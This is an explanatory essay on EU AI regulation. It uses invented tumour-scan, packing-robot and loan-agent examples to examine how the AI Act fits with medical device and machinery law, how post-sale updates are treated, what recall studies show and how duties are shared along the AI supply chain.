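In this invented example, a company sells software that marks suspected lung tumours on chest scans. One hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, of whom 100 have a tumour. The software marks 90 of these tumours and misses 10. It also raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 9,900 patients, or 495 people. A radiologist reads every scan and sees the marks.

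### One assessment under two laws

The Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 puts software that informs a diagnosis in class IIa or higher, with class IIb for software where a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health and class III where it could cause death or irreversible harm. A late cancer diagnosis can kill, which points to class III. The company might argue for class IIb because a radiologist also reads every scan.

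The tumour software is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act whether it is in Class IIa, IIb or III, because all three require a notified body. The Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), and the AI Board have issued joint guidance on how the two laws fit together. Member states are represented on both bodies, and the guidance is not binding. In it, they confirm that the AI Act does not move a device into a higher medical class. They also note that hospitals building software for their own patients need no notified body if they meet the conditions in the Medical Device Regulation. Their software is then not high-risk, even if it does the same job as the company's.

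The Medical Device Regulation already requires risk management and clinical evidence that the software works for its intended patients. The AI Act adds duties on training data, bias, automatic logs, human oversight, AI-specific vulnerabilities and risks to fundamental rights. For example, even if the clinical evidence shows that the software finds 90% of tumours, the company must also examine under Article 10 whether its training scans included enough women. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, so the company cannot use the shortcut available to the credit-scoring company.

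The company can satisfy the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation with one set of documents and one assessment. Article 8(2) of the AI Act lets it add the Act's tests and records to those it keeps for the Medical Device Regulation, and Article 17(3) lets it do the same with its quality system. Under Article 43(3), the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the medical assessment. In 2026 the European Union clarified that this procedure also applies to a medical device whose use is listed in Annex III. Emergency triage software that counts as a medical device in class IIa or above therefore needs assessment by a notified body, while other triage software needs only internal control.

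By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act duties it will limit where a product law already protects people equally well. This requirement is separate from proposals to take medical devices out of the Act's direct scope.

BSI (2025), which also assesses medical devices, lists what it checks in AI devices, including clear descriptions of the training and test data, a plan for managing changes, and the model's bias, robustness and concept drift. Concept drift is a change over time in how the data relate to the right answer, which can make an accurate model unreliable.

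However, the assessor may never read the file on the tumour software. For class IIb devices, a notified body must examine the technical file of at least one representative device in each group of similar devices before it issues a certificate. MDCG confirms that these sampling rules also apply to high-risk AI. If the company sells five similar imaging programs, the notified body could choose one of the other four. Sampling makes sense for syringes of different sizes, but two models trained on different scans can fail in quite different ways. Jacobs and colleagues question more generally whether procedures from product laws are suitable for assessing AI.

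### Four updates

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change after sale that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment even if the system stays with its current users.

Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn after sale from a new assessment, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and included them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Much imaging software does not learn by itself but is retrained by its maker and released as an update. The exemption does not mention such software, but the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes, so the result should be the same. According to MDCG, a change planned this way does not count as a change to the certified device under the Medical Device Regulation either.

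| Update | Planned in the first assessment | Not planned |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: the program no longer freezes when a name contains an apostrophe | No new assessment | No new assessment |
| Retraining on scans from new hospitals | No new assessment if the results stay within the plan's limits | Probably a new assessment |
| Lower threshold for marking a spot | No new assessment within the planned range | Probably a new assessment |
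| Marking blood clots as well as tumours | Possible in theory, but the company would need evidence on clots at the start | New assessment |

The bug fix needs no new assessment because it does not change what the software marks. But a fix to how the program adjusts a scan's brightness would give the model different images, and it might then mark different spots.

Retraining can make a model better on average but worse for some patients. Suppose the company tests the old and new versions on 1,000 tumours, 800 imaged on modern scanners and 200 on older ones. The old version finds 90% of the tumours in each group. The new version finds 95% of those imaged on modern scanners but only 80% of those imaged on older ones, so its overall rate rises to 92%. The first assessment is no longer good evidence of how well the software works at a hospital with an older scanner.

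Lowering the threshold doesn't change the model itself. In the example hospital, it might raise the number of tumours found from 90 to 95, but also raise false alarms from 495 to 990. Some of the extra 495 people would have unnecessary further scans or biopsies, and radiologists might begin to ignore the marks.

The company could argue that neither update "affects" compliance, because the software met the requirements before and still does. An authority could reply that nobody knows this until someone tests the new version. Recital 128 supports the authority, since it calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. But on that reading, almost any retraining would require a new assessment. A sensible middle position is to require one when the old test results no longer describe how the software performs for the patients who depend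 on it, which would cover both updates.

Detecting blood clots is the clearest case because it changes the software's intended purpose. The scans and most of the code may be the same, but evidence about how well the software finds tumours does not show how well it finds clots.

The Medical Device Regulation is more flexible about changes than the AI Act. A notified body that has certified a device's technical file can approve some changes with a supplement to the certificate, whereas the AI Act mentions only a new conformity assessment. The AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report by the think tank CERRE.

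The transitional rules may also discourage useful updates. Because a significant design change brings older software under the AI Act's high-risk duties, a company may prefer to leave an ageing model unchanged.

### When is it still the same product?

Unlike a cloth toy, software can change piece by piece after sale until little of the original is left. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, compares such cases to the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks are replaced one at a time.

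Ferrario describes hospital software that sorts patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its results. The hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's direct oversight. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

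Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only while its basic function, the requirements that define proper functioning, and how well it meets them overall stay the same. In the hospital case, the new fairness constraints and explanations change the requirements, so the original system no longer exists unless the provider planned for these changes. The AI Act reaches a similar result through intended purpose and compliance, but it has no overall measure of how well a system meets its requirements.

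To supply that measure, Ferrario suggests combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other qualities into one score with a few broad levels. Only a drop to a lower level would trigger a reassessment, so a trivial change in one figure would not cause months of paperwork. However, a good result can offset a bad one in a combined score. The retrained tumour software would improve a score based on the overall detection rate, even though patients scanned on older machines would be worse off. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the setting and the designer, and wants providers to declare and justify them.

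Ferrario finds no test in the Act for when copies of a system in different places count as separate products. If twelve hospitals each had a version tuned to their own scans, and one version began to miss tumours, an authority would have to decide whether to withdraw one product or twelve. Automatic logs help if they record which version read each scan, but the authority would still need to know how different two versions must be to count as separate.

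Nor can planning remove the difficulty. Ferrario considers it practically untenable to expect a provider to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI.

### Approving changes in advance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a range of future changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan. Congress added these plans to device law in December 2022. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the company will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If an update follows the approved plan, the company can release it without a new application. TechTarget reports that at the end of 2024 the agency finalised non-binding guidance meant to simplify the approval of AI devices.

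A plan for the tumour software could allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version finds at least 88% of tumours on every type of scanner. The retrained version above would fail, because it finds only 80% on older ones. The plan could also allow a lower threshold if false alarms stay below 8%, which would rule out the threshold that raises them to 10%. Detecting blood clots would normally require a new application, because changes under a plan should stay within the device's intended use.

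The EU's exemption works similarly but is less developed. MDCG asks for clearly specified changes, a description of expected performance, and ways to validate and manage later changes. It expected future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities. Until that guidance is issued, two notified bodies may demand quite different plans.

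Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A competitor may compare its device only with the version that the FDA originally cleared, not with versions later changed under a plan. Otherwise, each new device could differ slightly more from anything the agency had examined.

The same kind of creep can happen within a plan. If the plan allows each update's detection rate to be one percentage point lower than the previous version's, five updates could lower the rate from 90% to 85%, and the example hospital would miss 15 tumours a year instead of 10. A good plan therefore requires the company to compare every update with the original version. It should also require fresh test scans, since a company that reuses the same ones may tune its model to the test.

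Both systems save time by letting the company check its own updates. This is reasonable for small changes with clear limits, but it makes the quality of the first assessment more important.

### What recalls reveal about the first assessment

The best-known evidence comes from the United States. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Counting each recall of each device separately, there were 182 recalls, of which 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement.

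Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared through 510(k), a route that does not require companies to test a device on people in advance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

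The 43.4% is a share of recalls, not of devices, and almost 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Many devices were new, so their later recalls could not yet have happened, which makes early recalls look more common than they are. Lee and colleagues relied on public reports of validation and could not count faults that companies fixed through updates not labelled as recalls. They suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early. But large companies may also have more devices in use, which gives hospitals more chances to notice a fault. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the study's numbers.

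A newer study makes the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher recall rate than those with published studies. However, the 95% interval runs from a 16% lower rate to one three and a half times as high, so the data are consistent with no difference.

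Ren and colleagues also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use were recalled at more than three times the rate of devices without them, though the interval for this estimate also just includes the possibility of no effect. If the link is real, testing a model on stored scans would miss part of the problem, because it cannot show how radiologists will use the marks.

Together, the two studies moderately support asking for clinical evidence before sale. They are weaker evidence of how accurate devices are in practice, because a recall happens only after someone notices a fault, and a model could underperform for years without a recall. Healthcare Brew cites a March 2025 review in the journal *Healthcare*, which found that even AI programs with strong clinical data before sale "frequently" perform worse in diverse real-world settings.

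The American results may not apply in Europe, where the Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation. But that evaluation need not include a trial of the software in daily use, so a European hospital also has reason to check how the software performs on its own patients.

### Monitoring and what it misses

Suppose the example hospital buys a new scanner that produces sharper images than those the model was trained on. The software now finds 80 of the 100 tumours a year instead of 90. Nobody has changed the software, so there is no substantial modification and no new assessment.

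The AI Act deals with such drift mainly through post-market monitoring under Article 72. The company must use data from hospitals or other sources to check that the software still complies with Articles 8 to 15. Where relevant, it must also examine how the software interacts with other AI systems, which MDCG describes as the major change from existing medical-device monitoring. The company can combine this with its monitoring under the Medical Device Regulation if the protection is equivalent.

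Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 if someone has died. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, because the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious harm to health. A company would report a patient's death from a missed tumour under the medical rules, but it may have to report discrimination under the AI Act if its software misses far more tumours in women than in men.

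Both duties depend on someone noticing the tumours the software misses. The simplest form of monitoring is to count the patients it marks, but in the example that count falls only from 585 a year to 575, well within normal variation. Following up the marked patients does not help much either, because the hospital learns which alarms were false but nothing about tumours the software left unmarked.

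To count missed tumours, the hospital has to compare the scans with what doctors later found. Doing this for all 100 patients with tumours would show about 20 misses instead of 10. Software that still found 90% of tumours would miss 20 or more in only about one year in 500, so the hospital would have good reason to call the company. A small hospital with 20 such patients would see about four misses instead of two, but software that still found 90% of tumours would miss four or more about 13% of the time.

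The company can combine data from many hospitals, but this can hide a local problem. If it supplies twelve hospitals of the same size and only one has the new scanner, the overall detection rate falls from 90% to 89.2%. The company needs results for each hospital and each type of scanner, as well as the average.

Radiologists can provide a quicker check by reading some scans before they see the software's marks. Any tumours they find that the software did not mark give an early estimate of what it misses. Tumours that both overlooked may be found only when the patient returns with symptoms a year or two later. By then the company may have released several updates, and the doctors may have no reason to connect the late diagnosis with the software, in which case nobody files a report.

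Article 26 requires hospitals to monitor the software according to its instructions and to inform the company where relevant, but it does not expressly require them to track missed tumours. The company can partly address this by describing in the instructions how to compare a sample of scans with later diagnoses. It could also require the necessary data sharing in the sales contract, within the limits of data protection law. An understaffed hospital may still not make the comparison, and the company would then receive no reports of missed tumours even if the software were missing them.

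## Industrial robots: moving AI rules back into the product's own law

The maker of the tumour software has to satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation. Robot makers were likewise due to face both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, but in July 2026 the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

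A hypothetical company makes a robot arm that packs boxes beside factory workers. The arm uses a camera and an AI model to monitor the area, and it comes to a stop half a second after a person comes within one metre. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 centimetres in that time, which leaves 20 centimetres to spare.

### What machinery law already requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Its risk assessment is very similar to the process in Article 9 of the AI Act, including the order of measures. But risk in the Machinery Regulation means injury or damage to health, so violations of fundamental rights do not count.

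Several requirements deal with machines that learn:

- The risk assessment must cover planned changes in the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules, even while it is learning, if this could create a hazardous situation.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must be able to record data on its safety decisions and keep them for one year.
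- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The robot could therefore learn a faster way to pack boxes, but it could not shrink its stopping zone, even if it detected that workers rarely come closer than 60 centimetres.

Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. This requirement would probably cover a vest printed with a pattern that hides the wearer from the camera, although the regulation has no list of AI-specific attacks like the one in Article 15 of the AI Act.

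A notified body must always assess safety functions that rely on machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation does not define this phrase. Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that most AI models learn only before sale and stay fixed afterwards. It suggests that the term depends on what a system can do and not only on when it learns. The choice of reading has large effects:

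| Person detector | Broad reading: training before sale counts | Narrow reading: only learning after sale counts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning in the factory | Notified body | Notified body |
| Fixed, sold as a separate component | Notified body | Self-assessment if the maker follows standards that cover all the requirements |
| Fixed, built in by the robot maker | Notified body | Self-assessment |

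In the last case, the narrow reading would also take the detector out of the AI Act's high-risk class, because robot arms on their own do not need an outside assessment. The Commission's new requirements will cover only high-risk AI, so they would not apply to this detector either. The narrow reading would exempt a very common design from the rules written for it, although "self-evolving" is admittedly an odd description of a model that nobody changes after sale.

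### Before and after the transfer

Assuming that the robot's detector is high-risk, the transfer changes the following:

| | Machinery in Section A | Machinery in Section B |
|---|---|---|
| AI requirements | Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act apply directly | The Commission adds requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation |
| Designation of the notified body | Machinery Regulation and AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
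| Penalties | AI Act fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Penalties that each member state sets under the Machinery Regulation |
| Factory's duties as deployer | Article 26 of the AI Act | None under the AI Act for this detector |

The Commission will add the requirements through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and Council. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. They must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other product-embedded systems begin.

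Parliament or Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period. The European Union set the 2028 date to avoid a legal gap but provided no fallback. If the Commission is late or Parliament objects, the robot maker will have only the Machinery Regulation's existing rules to follow.

Until the Commission cites machinery standards on AI, manufacturers may use AI Act standards to gain the presumption of conformity with the new requirements. This helps little so far, because the Commission has not cited an AI Act standard for testing whether a detector misses people.

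Some protections may be lost in the transfer. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using high-risk AI at work, but the delegated acts do not have to include this duty. Workplace safety law may fill part of the gap.

The Machinery Regulation also defines substantial modification more narrowly than the AI Act. An unplanned change counts only if it creates or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. Suppose the company retrains the detector on installed robots and the new model takes 0.2 seconds longer to react. A worker can now walk 1.12 metres before the arm stops, which is more than the one-metre zone. The AI Act would probably require a new assessment because the change affects compliance. Under the Machinery Regulation, the company could argue that it only needs to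 widen the zone.

### Which AI counts as a safety component

Since the 2026 amendments, the term "safety component" has covered AI meant to protect people or property and AI whose failure would endanger them, but not AI that only adds convenience or efficiency.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces a related change to Article 6. Under this change, a product that needs outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as possible radio interference, does not make its AI high-risk.

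For software in the packing robot, the results would be roughly as follows:

- **In:** the detector that stops the arm, because its purpose is to prevent injury.
- **Out:** a program that chooses the fastest packing order, or one that rejects dented boxes.
- **In, despite its purpose:** a program that checks the gripper for wear, if a missed crack could drop a heavy box on someone.
- **Depends on the design:** a program that plans the arm's path. If an error could drive the arm into a worker, it is in. If a separate device always stops the arm first, it is probably out.

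According to a recital, the provider determines the intended purpose. The test based on failure still prevents a company from avoiding the high-risk class by calling its path planner "performance optimisation". The amendment is narrower than it first appears, because it mainly gives makers of harmless software a clear answer. Difficult cases still require an engineer to work out what happens when the software fails.

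The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of "safety component", which covers only components sold separately. A detector that the robot maker builds in can therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

### Limiting duties while keeping the AI Act in force

The European Union chose a milder solution for products that remain in Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where a product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. The limits must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

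For example, an AI system might stop a lift's doors when someone is in the way. If lift law already required equally good technical documentation, the Commission could limit the AI Act's documentation duty for that system. But lift law has no rules on training data, so the duty to use representative data would have to stay. Article 2(13) allows limits on the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not on monitoring after sale or incident reporting, which are in Articles 72 and 73.

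If the Commission did nothing, the lift maker would still have to meet every AI Act requirement, while the robot maker would not have to meet any of the new AI requirements. Article 2(13) is therefore the safer method for the public, but it helps companies more slowly because the Commission must compare the laws duty by duty.

### The dispute over double rules

Industry and several governments argued that product laws already cover the hazards and that a second set of rules adds cost without improving safety. The Machinery Regulation supports this argument, since it requires almost the same steps as Article 9, explicitly covers learning machines and requires a notified body to assess self-evolving safety functions. Robot builders also know things that a general AI law cannot contain. For example, a delay of 0.2 seconds is irrelevant for tumour software but can determine whether a robot's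 arm hits someone.

Lawyers made a similar case for medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* warns that complying with both laws would cause "regulatory complexity and delayed market access".

The European Union accepted part of this argument, writing that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps" and citing the specific nature of machinery to justify the transfer. The European Commission's original proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was more modest. It promised guidelines on how the two laws fit together and stated that its amendments did not affect which systems the AI Act covered or the substantive requirements for them. Its estimate of €297 million to €433 million in savings was for that package, so it doesn't show what moving machinery saves.

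Consumer groups and other critics replied that sector rules miss violations of rights and faults specific to AI, and that splitting the law weakens it. Recital 37 of the amending regulation supports their case. It states that the AI Act deals with bias, unpredictable behaviour, attacks and other AI-specific risks, and complements product laws "without duplicating them". It also states that companies can already combine the two laws' risk and quality management. If so, clearer guidance could have removed much of the double work.

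A robot arm illustrates what critics fear. A conventional light curtain stops the arm when someone interrupts a beam. Engineers can list its possible faults, such as a broken lamp, and ensure that each one stops the arm, as the Machinery Regulation requires. An AI detector that overlooks a kneeling worker has no broken part. It might detect everyone in 1,000 tests with standing people but miss one in 20 who kneel to pick up a box. If workers kneel near the arm 40 times a day, it would fail to detect them twice a day on average. Machinery law forbids errors in control logic that lead to hazardous situations, but it does not require training images to include people kneeling.

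Some harms involve no physical injury. Suppose the detector mistakes a wheelchair several metres away for a person within reach and keeps stopping the arm, so the employer moves the wheelchair user to another job. The AI Act treats this as a risk to fundamental rights. But the Commission may add only "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation, and it is doubtful how far these can cover such discrimination.

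Splitting the law can also create new duplicate work. A company that sells the same person detector for robots and lift doors would follow the Machinery Regulation for the robots and the AI Act for the doors. If the requirements diverge, it may need two sets of tests.

For robots, the argument about injuries is stronger than the one about rights. Most packing robots do not judge people, and the AI Act still covers those that do. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, points out that AI in a machine can still be high-risk if the Act lists its use. If the employer bought a version of the robot whose camera also rated how fast each worker packs, that function would fall under the Act's employment heading, and the Act would apply to it in full. The safety case for the transfer is reasonable, but it depends on the Commission adding rules on training data and testing by 2028.

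### The proposal for medical devices

Medical devices are still in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, but that could change. On 16 December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* set out changes to the laws on medical devices and diagnostic tests, including their place in the annex. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, both laws would move to Section B, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements would apply only if the Commission later adopted an act applying them.

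Parliament tried to make this change sooner, through the 2026 amending regulation. Medical Device Network reports that a large majority supported it on 26 March 2026. But on 7 May, Parliament and Council agreed to leave medical devices in Section A, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

That agreement did not end the Commission's separate proposal. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote in December. The Council must also agree before anything changes, so the maker of the tumour software should still prepare to meet both laws.

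The medical proposal is weaker than the machinery transfer in one important respect. Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it adopts further rules under the medical laws. For machinery, the Commission must adopt, by a fixed date, rules that reflect those requirements. But assessors of high-risk medical AI would have to meet some of the AI Act's conditions for notified bodies, while the amending regulation sets no such condition for machinery assessors.

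The loss could also be greater in medicine. A model that misses more tumours in women than in men causes both injury and discrimination, and the Medical Device Regulation deals mainly with the injury. Supporters of the move can answer that a single law with good AI rules would be easier to follow than two. Medical Device Network quotes an expert who favours this but is unsure when or whether it will happen.

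### General questions, product-specific answers

Moving the AI rules for machinery into the Machinery Regulation is weak evidence that a single set of AI requirements cannot work, because the Commission has to carry over the same requirements. Many questions are the same for every product. The makers of the robot, the tumour software and the recruitment tool all need to know whether their data represent the people the system will encounter, and whether an update has made the system worse for some of them.

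The answers differ because one company has to measure stopping distances, another has to measure missed tumours, and the third has to measure lost job interviews. Under the New Legislative Framework, such details belong in standards, and the EU could have had those standards written without moving machinery to Section B. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and a product law. A standard for the packing robot would need a test with kneeling workers and a limit on reaction time, and the people writing it would have to understand both machine learning and robot brakes.

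## General-purpose models and agents: products without one intended purpose

The packing robot has one job, so its maker can list what might go wrong and test for it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many jobs, most of which its developer cannot foresee. An AI agent uses such a model to plan and carry out a series of actions, such as searching the web or sending an email, with little human approval between steps. The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models but does not define "agent". Legally, an agent is an AI system like any other, and whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose.

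### What depends on the intended purpose

A system's intended purpose determines which hazards are relevant. Triage software can miss a heart attack and recruitment software can discriminate, but a model that could do either job and many others has no definite list of hazards. The purpose also determines which tests are needed. The triage company knew to collect emergency calls because its software would handle them. The purpose also helps determine who is responsible, because a company that gives a system a high-risk purpose generally becomes its provider.

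The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it difficult for a provider to avoid the high-risk duties by staying vague about a system's purpose. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising shows the system ranking job applicants. The guidelines will not be binding, even if the Commission adopts them.

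The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) that, under the same draft, reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of a system's intended purpose. A company that clearly excludes recruitment in all its materials could therefore keep its system out of the high-risk class even if it expects a few employers to ignore the exclusion. Nannini and colleagues advise companies that sell general-purpose agent platforms to either exclude high-risk uses through contracts and technical limits or design for the strictest rules they can foresee. Exclusion is much cheaper, so most companies will probably choose it and leave the high-risk duties to their customers.

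### A small firm builds a loan adviser

In this invented example, a firm with eight employees builds a loan-advice agent on a large AI company's model. The agent reads a user's bank statements, searches lenders' websites, compares the offers and fills in an application. It has 20,000 users a year.

Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. An agent that only compares interest rates does not do this, but a version that estimates for lenders how likely someone is to repay does. An agent that calculates how much users can afford to borrow is harder to classify, because it assesses their ability to repay but gives the result to them and not to a lender.

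The firm could not avoid the high-risk class by having an employee approve each assessment. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for. Splitting the product in two would not help either. Wilson Sonsini explains that an agent that collected the data and a separate program that calculated the score would count as one system.

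The firm is the provider of the agent, and the AI company is the provider of the model. The firm would also become a model provider if it retrained the model heavily enough. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set the threshold at one third of the computing power used for the original training. Training the model further on a few thousand conversations about loans would fall far below that. According to Nannini and colleagues, critics consider the threshold too broad in some cases and too narrow in others, and a court could choose another.

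### What the firm can and cannot know

The firm can test the finished agent, for example by inventing 2,000 borrowers, asking for advice on behalf of each, and counting how often the agent gets the monthly repayment wrong. It can also change the name on an application and see whether the advice changes. But if it does, the firm cannot inspect the training data to find out why, and may not know whether the AI company has found the same fault.

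*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr 2026, for the think tank CERRE) lists what a supplier may need to share. For the risk management duty in Article 9, the list includes the risks the supplier has found, its measures against them and the scope of its tests. For Article 15, it includes how performance varies between settings, what could make performance worse, known vulnerabilities and available updates.

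Some of this information is sensitive, because describing an unrepaired weakness could help an attacker. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could give such details to an authority or a trusted third party, but notes that the Act does not currently provide a separate legal basis for this. The firm must also keep the logs it controls, but when it uses the model over the internet, it typically cannot access the logs that the AI company's service generates.

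Whatever the firm's contract provides, it has some help from Article 53, which requires model developers to supply technical documentation. Nannini and colleagues explain that a company building an agent must obtain this documentation and take the model's known limitations into account in its own risk management. The documentation covers the model in general, so the firm will probably have to find out for itself how the model treats a self-employed borrower with three bank accounts.

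### When a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a customer or other third party becomes the provider in three situations: it puts its own name on a high-risk system, it substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or it changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk. For the loan agent, the results are as follows:

| What happens | Provider with high-risk duties | Who must help that provider |
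|---|---|---|
| The firm sells an agent that only compares loans | None | Nobody under Article 25 |
| The firm sells lenders a version that assesses borrowers | The firm | The AI company and other suppliers |
| A bank uses the comparison agent to assess borrowers | The bank | The firm, unless it has ruled out high-risk use |
| A bank sells the firm's assessment version under its own name | The bank, though a contract can divide the duties differently | The firm |

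When a bank changes the agent's purpose, the firm is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate closely with the bank. In 2026 the European Union specified what this cooperation includes. Where relevant, the firm must make available enough technical documentation to assess compliance, give the bank targeted technical access, including for testing, and tell it about known limitations and failure modes, such as the agent often misreading irregular income.

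The firm can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not change the agent into a high-risk system. If the bank did so anyway, it would still become the provider, but it would have no right under Article 25(2) to the documents it needs. A careful bank would then look for another product, but a careless one might go ahead with an assessment based partly on guesswork, and any resulting harm would fall on rejected borrowers.

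When the firm itself sells the version that assesses borrowers, Article 25(4) requires the firm and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply fully with the Act. The 2026 amendments added AI models to the supplies this requirement covers. Companies that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

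Article 25(4) gives suppliers no opt-out. Schnurr proposes letting them rule out high-risk use, unless they advertised their product for that use or knowingly accepted it. He also wants the duty to cover only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. Otherwise, he warns, suppliers could face a large number of requests, and some might stop serving providers of high-risk systems. The concern is reasonable, but the proposal would narrow the text considerably and would suit large suppliers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series that included his paper, though CERRE states that its research is academically independent.

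Without some limit, the two paragraphs could also conflict. A firm that has ruled out high-risk use owes the bank no help under Article 25(2). But the bank could try to demand the same help under Article 25(4), because the firm still supplied an AI system that the bank uses in a high-risk system. In May 2026 the European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

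The written agreement is least practical for services an agent finds while running. If the loan agent consults 40 lenders' websites, a literal reading could require 40 agreements, some with companies that do not know the agent exists. The exemption for open-source tools does not help, because free public websites are usually not open source.

### Edwards's case against the single maker

In *Expert opinion* (2022), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards made the best-known argument that AI does not fit the product-safety model. She criticised the Commission's 2021 proposal and an early Council text, months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal put most duties on the provider, on the reasoning that the maker of a dishwasher or a toy knows best how to make it safe. Edwards objected that "AI is not a dishwasher", because what later companies do with a system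 can matter as much as how its first maker built it.

Edwards describes a chain of suppliers. A researcher publishes a training method, a start-up uses it to train a model, a cloud company builds the model into a paid service, and a government department uses the service to deal with the public. The system may become high-risk only at the last step. The department may lack access to the training data, engineers who could change the model, and the legal right to change it. The researcher, the start-up and the cloud company can all say they never intended a high-risk use.

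Edwards argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose system in the abstract, because the harm depends on how it is used. The same facial recognition software could control entry to a prison or choose advertisements for shoppers. The Council's draft made the company that chose a high-risk use responsible for compliance, which she welcomed. But it also freed the supplier of the general-purpose system from responsibility. She objected to this because the large technology companies control the models, the data and the means of changing them.

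The EU has since answered part of this criticism. Model developers now have their own duties, and the amended Article 25 gives the department a claim to documents and technical access. But the Act still treats one company as the provider of each high-risk system and leaves much of the rest to contracts. Edwards preferred the approach of the courts in data protection cases, where they have tried to divide responsibility among several companies according to what each one controls. She also thought customers were highly unlikely to get the access they need by contract. An eight-person firm negotiating with one of the world's largest AI companies will probably have to accept standard terms. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for such agreements.

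### Actions that nobody assessed

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after it goes on sale.

As with the tumour software, the firm needs no new assessment for behaviour it planned and tested, such as choosing between a calculator and a search engine. If the agent keeps learning from its users and the firm did not plan for this, the changes may well require one.

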